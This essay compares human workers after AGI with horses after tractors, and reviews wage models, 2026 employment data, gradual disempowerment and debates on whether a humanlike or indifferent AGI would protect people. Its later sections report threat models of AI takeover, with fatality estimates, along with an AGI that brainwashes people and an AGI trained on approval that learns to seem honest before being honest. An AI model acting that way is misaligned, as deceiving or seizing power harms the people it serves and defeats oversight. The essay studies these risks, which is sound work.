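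AI is also much easier to multiply. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years, but a company with the computers to run a program can copy it in minutes. So wherever AI is even slightly cheaper than a person, its numbers can grow quickly.

#### Humans can use technology and capital

A farmer can make a good living from cheap food because modern machinery lets one person grow so much of it. Tabarrok expects new technology and investment to make people more productive in the same way. Tractors didn't make horses more productive, because horses couldn't drive them.

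He is partly answering Matthew Barnett of the automation company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI could push wages below subsistence. In Barnett's simplest model, AI is a huge addition to the workforce. In a standard version of such a model, output equals B × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where B is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers, human or artificial. If L grows a thousandfold and nothing else changes, output rises only a hundredfold, so output per worker and the wage fall to a tenth of what they were.

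Investors would then build more, because each machine would have plenty of workers to use it. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would recover completely, unless land was scarce, and the best factory sites may already be taken. If land accounted for a tenth of output and its supply were fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would raise output only about 500 times. Wages would settle at about half their old level unless technology improved. Tabarrok quotes Barnett as agreeing that faster innovation could more than offset this loss, so they disagree mainly about which effect would be larger.

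New technology helps workers only if someone invests in equipment for them to use. Suppose an investor can spend $10,000 either on tools that let a human designer produce an extra $1,000 of work a year, or on computers that produce $3,000 of work a year without a designer. The investor buys the computers. Tractors raised farmers' wages because they needed a driver, but a self-driving machine would not raise them.

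#### Humans own the AI

Tabarrok expects the owners of AI to spend much of the income it generates on things that people provide, such as restaurant service and handmade goods. When machines replaced horses, the people who gained from cheap food and transport mostly spent their money on things horses couldn't supply. Racing still needed horses, but demand for it supported only a small fraction of their former population.

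Ownership also matters more directly, because people can live on investments. Leontief gave the example of a prosperous farming family in Iowa. By 1982 machines did most of the work that had taken the family 75 or 80 hours a week fifty years earlier. The family's labour earned no more than before, perhaps less, but they lived much better because they owned the machines. But, as Conversable Economist points out, most of their neighbours had left farming by then.

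In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think that most people could be in the position of the Iowa family. They accept that wages may fall below subsistence but expect living standards to soar. Even a small pension fund or a house might be enough to retire on in a vastly larger economy, and governments could support people who owned nothing. They compare humanity with the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6 per cent of the country's workforce and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month, while migrants do most of the work. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

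This is the best of the three replies, because it doesn't require human labour to keep its value. But it depends on politics. Qataris live well because the state gives them a share of its gas revenue, and the migrants who do the work don't receive the same benefits. Barnett and colleagues, whose company aims to bring about full automation, say that the risk of destitution is small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", which leaves out most of the world's population.

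### How far had AI replaced people by late 2026?

By early November 2026, American employers had not laid off workers in large numbers. They laid off about 1 per cent of their employees in September, and in early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the payrolls of a fixed group of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million employees. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the least exposed ones. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed ones. Older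 workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were mostly in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

This doesn't prove that AI was the cause, since the gap shrinks after accounting for education and is smaller in national surveys. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to workers with less exposure to AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

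White-collar employment in the United States was about 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, according to a report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may account for some of that shortfall.

Companies seem to be keeping experienced staff but hiring fewer beginners, much as farmers kept their old horses but bred fewer colts. Sentiment may delay the replacement of workers too. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, suggests that managers like having people to boss around and don't want to feel guilty about cutting jobs. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace up to 9 per cent of workers eventually, and think much of this may happen in recessions, as earlier losses of routine jobs did.

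The labour analyst Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is fairly confident that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment, though he expects many painful job changes. The data don't contradict him yet. But the horse population was near its peak when the tractor was still a poor substitute, so we can't infer from healthy employment figures today how people would fare once AI was a general substitute for human labour.

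### Why might institutions stop serving people?

Even if AI made everyone richer, people might lose the power to keep their share. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen slowly, without any AI rebelling or seizing control.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people fairly well today. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they can't work without them. Companies need employees, who spend their wages on what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

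Kulveit and colleagues explain how AI could weaken three of the ties between a government and its citizens.

- If most tax revenue comes from AI companies, a government has less reason to educate people or keep them healthy.
- If machines do the work of police and soldiers, a ruler no longer has to worry that the troops will refuse to fire on a crowd.
- If AI drafts and interprets the law, ordinary people may find it too complicated to use in their own defence.

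This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human commanders may fear falling behind a rival. Replacing people is a sensible decision for each company or country, but together these decisions reduce the need for people.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might remain comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and materials. Humans might then resemble cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Lowenstein similarly points out that people still like horses, but not enough to set aside the huge area of land that once grew their feed.

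Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy stopped protecting people, the burden would shift to the government. Citizens living on state payments would depend on the state more than ever, while the state would depend on them less.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Governments funded by oil don't need a productive population, and many neglect their people. AI could give every government and large company this kind of income. Drago and Laine focus more on the people who would control AI and have no reason to invest in anyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even those people could lose control.

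### Would rich democracies neglect their citizens?

Not every oil state fits the pessimistic view, because some governments that could have ignored their people still looked after them. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend more on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt this would help after AGI, because a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less to fear.

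Norway is a more hopeful example. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its public investment fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research finding that countries that were fairly democratic before they found oil mostly avoided its political harms. Today's rich democracies would therefore start closer to Norway's position than to Equatorial Guinea's. But Norway still needs its people to run the country and staff the army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if it no longer needed them.

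Barnett and colleagues raise probably the strongest objection. Over the past century, rich countries have increased public social spending from under 10 per cent of national output to between 15 and 35 per cent. Much of it goes to people who work little or not at all, such as pensioners and disabled people. Governments that cared only about productive citizens would have cut this spending long ago, and the wealthy would presumably have stopped it if they controlled politics.

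This is good evidence that people can get help from the state without being useful to it. However, all of that growth happened while governments depended on workers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners are among the citizens the state has to keep satisfied, most of whom still work or will one day. Nobody knows whether the same politics would survive if no voter's work mattered. The decline of child labour, which Barnett and colleagues also cite as a precedent, has a similar weakness, because the children who stopped working had parents to support them.

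The forecast itself is also open to objection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments could interrupt that progress, or people could notice that they are losing influence and regain it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments or the public would act in time, because companies that profit from AI can use their money to shape policy and public opinion. That obstacle is serious but not insurmountable, since slave owners and tobacco companies also had money and political influence and still lost important battles.

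### How humans differ from horses

Leontief joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and paid for it from the military budget. Humans can vote, and a majority that lost its wages would have reason to support redistribution. But their votes would help only if officials and soldiers, whether human or AI, carried out the result.

People can also own the machines that replace them, which horses could not. Ownership protects those who have property before wages fall, as long as courts continue to enforce their rights. Anyone who has only their labour to sell would need others to share with them.

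Humans can use the law to slow or forbid a substitute, whereas the horse's defenders had to rely on persuasion and failed to stop farmers from buying tractors. Florida banned cultivated meat partly to protect its ranchers, and legislators could similarly reserve some jobs, such as judging criminal trials, for people. Such laws would be expensive if AI did the work much better, and a country that adopted many of them might fall behind its rivals.

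Unlike farm horses, humans decide for themselves whether to have children. If their work became less valuable, their numbers would not fall in the same way, but more people would need support other than wages.

The most important difference between people and the horses that tractors replaced may be that people can plan ahead. They can discuss AGI before it exists and decide how to share what it produces. They could buy public stakes in AI companies, as Norway invested its oil money, or shorten the working week, as Leontief proposed. The timing matters because workers have more bargaining power while others still need their work. A general strike could bring down a government today, but it would achieve little in a country where machines did all the work.

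## Would a humanlike AGI protect people it did not need?

If people lost their wages and political power to AGI, a lot would depend on what the AGI wanted. One proposal is to give it motives modelled on human ones, including compassion. But humans have those motives and still use animals on an enormous scale when they benefit from it. This record suggests that a humanlike AGI with no use for people would seldom exploit them, but it gives much less reason to expect that the AGI would protect them.

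### Building an AGI with human social instincts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes works on how to give good motives to a hypothetical "brain-like" AGI, one that learns roughly as a human brain does. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out almost blank and learns throughout life. The Steering Subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives, such as those that make pain feel bad and make eating pleasant when a person is hungry. Byrnes thinks that compassion, spite and the sense of fairness also develop from inborn drives.

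A brain-like AGI would have a reward function in place of these drives. This code scores what happens to the system and so shapes what it comes to want, and programmers could put anything they liked in it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers which human drives they should copy. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us. Byrnes would leave out two other drives, which make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to pick fights with them.

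Byrnes wants to keep both drives, sympathy and the wish for approval, because sympathy alone could be disastrous. An AGI that cared only about how much pleasure people felt might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In humans, the wish for approval develops into pride in being a certain kind of person, such as one who is honest or respects what others want. He hopes something similar would restrain the AGI.

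His argument for copying humans is that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently humanlike AGI probably can too, and if they can't, no plan will work. But he is far from confident. Nobody knows how to write the reward function, and he thinks human extinction is the likely result in the scenario he considers, where brain-like AGI arrives suddenly and attempts to stop it have failed.

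### The argument from animals

In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests that anyone who wants to know how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans should start with how humans treat animals. He admits that the analogy is imperfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". *Planet of the Apps* (2016), the Financial Times' review of the book, asked whether computers will one day treat us as we treat chickens.

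The analogy is more informative about a humanlike AGI than about other kinds, because the motives would be similar. But chickens are the wrong animals to compare with people whom an AGI doesn't need. Farmers keep chickens in crowded sheds because chickens are useful. The horse after the tractor is a better comparison, and it suggests an argument along these lines:

1. Humans have mostly stopped using weaker beings when the use stopped paying.
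2. An AGI with humanlike motives would behave in the same way.
3. It would have better means of getting what it wanted than human labour or human bodies.
4. It would therefore have little reason to exploit people.
5. Humans have often done little for the beings they stopped using, so the AGI would have no proven reason to protect people either.

#### Did people stop only when the use stopped paying?

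Farm horses and whaling for lamp oil fit the first premise well, but British slavery does not, because it was still profitable when it ended. This exception matters because the beneficiaries were human, as they would be if an AGI protected people. But the abolitionists were freeing members of their own species. The main uncertainty in the second premise is whether an AGI would see humans as fellow persons or as something more like horses.

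#### Would a humanlike AGI share the pattern?

Byrnes thinks people have inborn ways of recognising other people, by their faces, walk, speech and touch. These reliably lead them to care about their families but not about bacteria. Animals fall in between, and people disagree about flies and bees. An AGI with similar instincts might exclude humans from its concern. It might also include too much, and divert resources from people to the "welfare" of teddy bears.

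He is inclined to tune the AGI to care specifically about people. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to, and he says people mostly do want that "when it's costless". If the tuning worked, our treatment of animals would be a poor guide to how the AGI would treat us. Human social instincts evolved for dealing with other humans and extend to animals only as a side effect, whereas the AGI's would be aimed at humans from the start. A better guide would be how people treat strangers who are too old or ill to work. Rich countries mostly look after them, though people have also done terrible things to groups they regarded as less than human.

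The line can also shift when it is convenient. According to Byrnes, whether we empathise with someone or shut them out depends partly on which feels better. The experiments in which meat eaters rated an animal's mind lower after a reminder of slaughter are probably an example. *Inhuman animals* (Gradidge, Alcañiz-Colomer and Loughnan, 2023) compares this with the way people deny full humanity to other groups. An AGI with the same tendency might come to care less about human suffering if it wanted to build on land where people lived. It would have less reason to do so if it gave up almost nothing by leaving them alone.

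#### Could designers choose more compassion than average?

Designers could model a humanlike AGI on unusually altruistic people, such as those who give a kidney to a stranger, rather than on the average person. They could also leave out spite, as Byrnes proposes, and choose whose approval the AGI would want.

More sympathy isn't always safer, though, because very strong sympathy leads back to the heroin drips. Byrnes reasons that some level must exist between sympathy too weak to matter and sympathy that overwhelms everything else, but he doesn't know what it is. Training could also produce the wrong trait. An AGI rewarded with approval may learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, since people react to how it comes across, and it could learn to seem compassionate before it is compassionate for the same reason.

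Power may be a more serious difficulty. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AGI might think of lies that nobody could ever detect, so the prospect of shame would not restrain it. But Byrnes worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and is happy to annoy people when he is sure he is right, so he concludes that he is protecting his self-image more than avoiding punishment. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in his view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is debatable, because Lee's government detained opponents without trial. Byrnes thinks virtue can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the motives are set up correctly.

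People's treatment of farm animals is a harsh test of this, because humans have almost complete power over the animals, which can't shame anyone. Some people give up meat anyway, but most don't. An AGI with the motives of a typical person might therefore treat people well only when doing so required little sacrifice, as the second premise implies. One with the motives of a committed vegetarian might treat them much better.

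The choice of temperament would also matter more for an AGI than for any person. Humans vary, so a small minority who care about donkeys can open a donkey sanctuary. A million copies of one AGI might include no such minority, or no cruel minority if the original was kind. Designers could select for unusual compassion, but they might not, because Byrnes expects them to take the risk of extinction lightly.

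#### Would it have better means than using people?

The third premise is the easiest to accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who study the dangers of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares compares people with cows. He says we keep cows partly because we can't yet rearrange their matter into something more useful to us, and he thinks their numbers may collapse once companies can grow meat without them. He argues that a capable enough AI could likewise turn the matter in a human body into a better trading partner than the human.

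Humanlike motives create an exception, however, because an AGI that enjoyed admiration would need someone to admire it. Byrnes worries that it might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could feel more adulation than any human can now. If simulated admirers took fewer resources, though, it might not need people after all. Being wanted for company isn't always good for animals either. Pug owners usually love their dogs, but breeders have given pugs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe.

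### Four ways to treat a being that is not needed

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that exploitation is unlikely. At least four things can happen to a being once its old use ends.

| Treatment | Animal case | Possible human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation for a new purpose | Manufacturers made margarine from whale oil after kerosene had replaced it in lamps. | An AGI alters people to make them admire it more. |
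| Neglect | People leave most wild animals to face hunger, disease and predators alone. | People keep their farms and towns but get no help from AGI. |
| Loss of land and resources | Companies clear forests where orang-utans live to plant oil palms. | Industry run by AGI takes the land, energy or sunlight that people need. |
| Protection | Governments maintain a moratorium on commercial whaling. | An AGI reserves enough of the Earth for people and defends it. |

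Neglect would be much less dangerous for people than for farm horses, which depended on farmers to breed and feed them. People who kept their land could grow food and trade with one another as they do now. They could live this way, though they would miss out on whatever AGI could have given them, such as cures for diseases.

Neglect can lead to loss of land even when no one wishes harm. People clear orang-utan habitat to plant oil palms, and they need not dislike orang-utans to do so. Whales were luckier because few people wanted to use the open ocean in ways that required removing them. Whether humans would be more like whales or orang-utans depends on how much an AGI would gain by taking over the Earth's surface, and on whether it cared enough about humans to forgo that gain.

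### The dispute over cheap kindness

Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them. It could burn the living matter on Earth for energy, which would let it do everything else slightly faster. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It would also have reason to get rid of people because they might build a rival superintelligence. The remaining horses survive because some humans like having them around, and Soares says an AI that felt that way about people would spare them. But it would have to prefer having people around to anything else it could make from the same matter.

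The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should estimate how much an AI would gain by harming people. He puts the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month, which is trivial compared with how long it could use the resources there. The advantage of harming people (A) would then be so small that even a tiny willingness to sacrifice (M) would exceed it.

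A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. As Christiano says, people would spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as respecting gods they doubt exist. A millionth is about $100 million, and one American charity, the ASPCA, raises more than that for animals each year. But people also slaughter tens of billions of farm animals a year, because the advantage of eating them is worth much more than a millionth of humanity's income. So human kindness towards animals supports Christiano's argument only if keeping people alive would take as small a share of an AGI's resources as he thinks.

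Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) makes a related argument, that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth alone merely because the solar system is so large, as some AI enthusiasts expect. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth would lose that share of its energy. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't send strangers $77 merely because he can afford to. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault's willingness to give matters far more than his wealth. Chance is unlikely to save the Earth either. If Arnault gave away his fortune at random in sums of $77, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible ways to spend $77 than that.

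This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone. It doesn't refute Christiano, who is arguing about an AI that cares slightly about people, and Yudkowsky says he meant his analogy narrowly. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly, and what it would care about.

#### Would slight concern be there, and for whom?

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans", but thinks it might then build improved imitations and let the originals die. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but change it into something else, to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes.

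People who share Christiano's view reply that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know of, do care a little about weaker creatures, even though they evolved and were not designed to be kind. They also think that someone who wanted to help another species would normally notice if it hated the help, and try something else. Noticing is easier with a species that can say it objects. Even affectionate owners have their cats neutered without being able to ask them first.

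A humanlike AGI would strengthen Christiano's position. Soares mostly doubts that developers can produce any concern for people, whereas Byrnes's proposal, if it worked, would produce it deliberately. The worry about imitations would remain, because an AGI that loved human company might prefer the company of something it had designed.

#### When slight concern is not enough

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs seized power against their developers' intentions. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would fail to save most people from the effects of rapid industrial growth. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive would exist and be enough to save most people from those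 effects. After adding deaths during the takeover and other dangers, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

Competition is one reason a small motive to protect people might fail. Suppose several AIs are racing to claim resources in space. One that waited a month to spare the Earth might lose a tenth of what it could have claimed, even if the delay reduced the AIs' combined resources by less than a billionth. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. An impatient AI, one that valued resources now much more than resources later, might not wait either.

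An AI that cared very little about people might also do very little for them. Greenblatt notes that it could keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. He estimates that preserving the Earth would take probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as computer copies of their brains would take perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to keep the copies would keep people in existence, but many of them would regard being reduced to a copy as death.

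All these probabilities are guesses, and other people have made very different ones. A commenter on Greenblatt's post put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone, though they say their book's title doesn't express complete certainty. None of these estimates is for an AGI whose designers succeeded in giving it humanlike compassion. Such an AGI would presumably be less dangerous.

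#### What people do when kindness is cheap

People act on their moral views more readily when doing so takes less sacrifice, which gives Christiano some support. Empathy seems to work similarly. According to Faunalytics' *Empathy For Animals Does Not Have To Be Zero-Sum*, people tend to avoid it when the material or mental burden seems greater than the benefits. A richer and more capable being would give up less by helping, so it could act on much weaker concern than we can.

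But people often refuse small costs too. Egg hatcheries around the world kill billions of male chicks a year because males don't lay. Machines can now identify the males before they hatch, which adds perhaps a cent or two, or several per cent, to the price of an egg. Germany and France have restricted the killing, but hatcheries in most countries carry on. Several per cent is far more than a billionth, so this is weak evidence about whether people would refuse costs that small.

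When something takes so few resources, people may fail to do it because organising it isn't worth the trouble. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at fulfilling very small priorities unrelated to their main work. An AGI might be better at this, because it could assign one of its copies to the job. It would still need a motive, and an AGI that had inherited our habit of not thinking about the beings we displace might never consider protecting people.

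### The Amish and their horses

Old Order Amish communities in North America still plough with horses and drive horse-drawn buggies, although tractors and cars would be cheaper for many purposes. Some people have suggested that, to a horse, the Amish are like a superintelligence that shares its values, because they could replace horses but choose not to. If an AGI valued humans in the same way, people might keep their place in the world long after machines could do everything better.

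The comparison is encouraging in one respect, because Amish restraint has lasted for about a century in a society full of tractors, which shows that a group can refuse a profitable substitute for a long time. The motive also resembles the one Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would produce, since the Amish take pride in living by their community's standards and would lose its respect if they didn't.

The Amish still use horses mainly because they restrict cars and tractors to keep their communities close and their farms small. The horses benefit as a side effect, but owners often sell those that can no longer work, and some of these end up slaughtered. An AGI with similar motives might keep people in jobs because it liked a world with human workers, then lose interest in anyone too old or ill to work. To value humans for themselves, it would have to be more like the farmers who kept feeding their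 old horses after buying a tractor, though even those farmers didn't breed new ones.

Perhaps the Amish are a better model for humans than their horses. The United States is far richer and more powerful than the Amish and doesn't need them, yet it mostly lets them live as they wish. Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Many people would be content if AGI treated humanity like that. But the Amish own their land, can vote, and share legal protections for religious freedom with their much more numerous neighbours. A court that ruled against them would have weakened rights that other Americans wanted for themselves. An AGI might have no such reason to respect the rights of humans.
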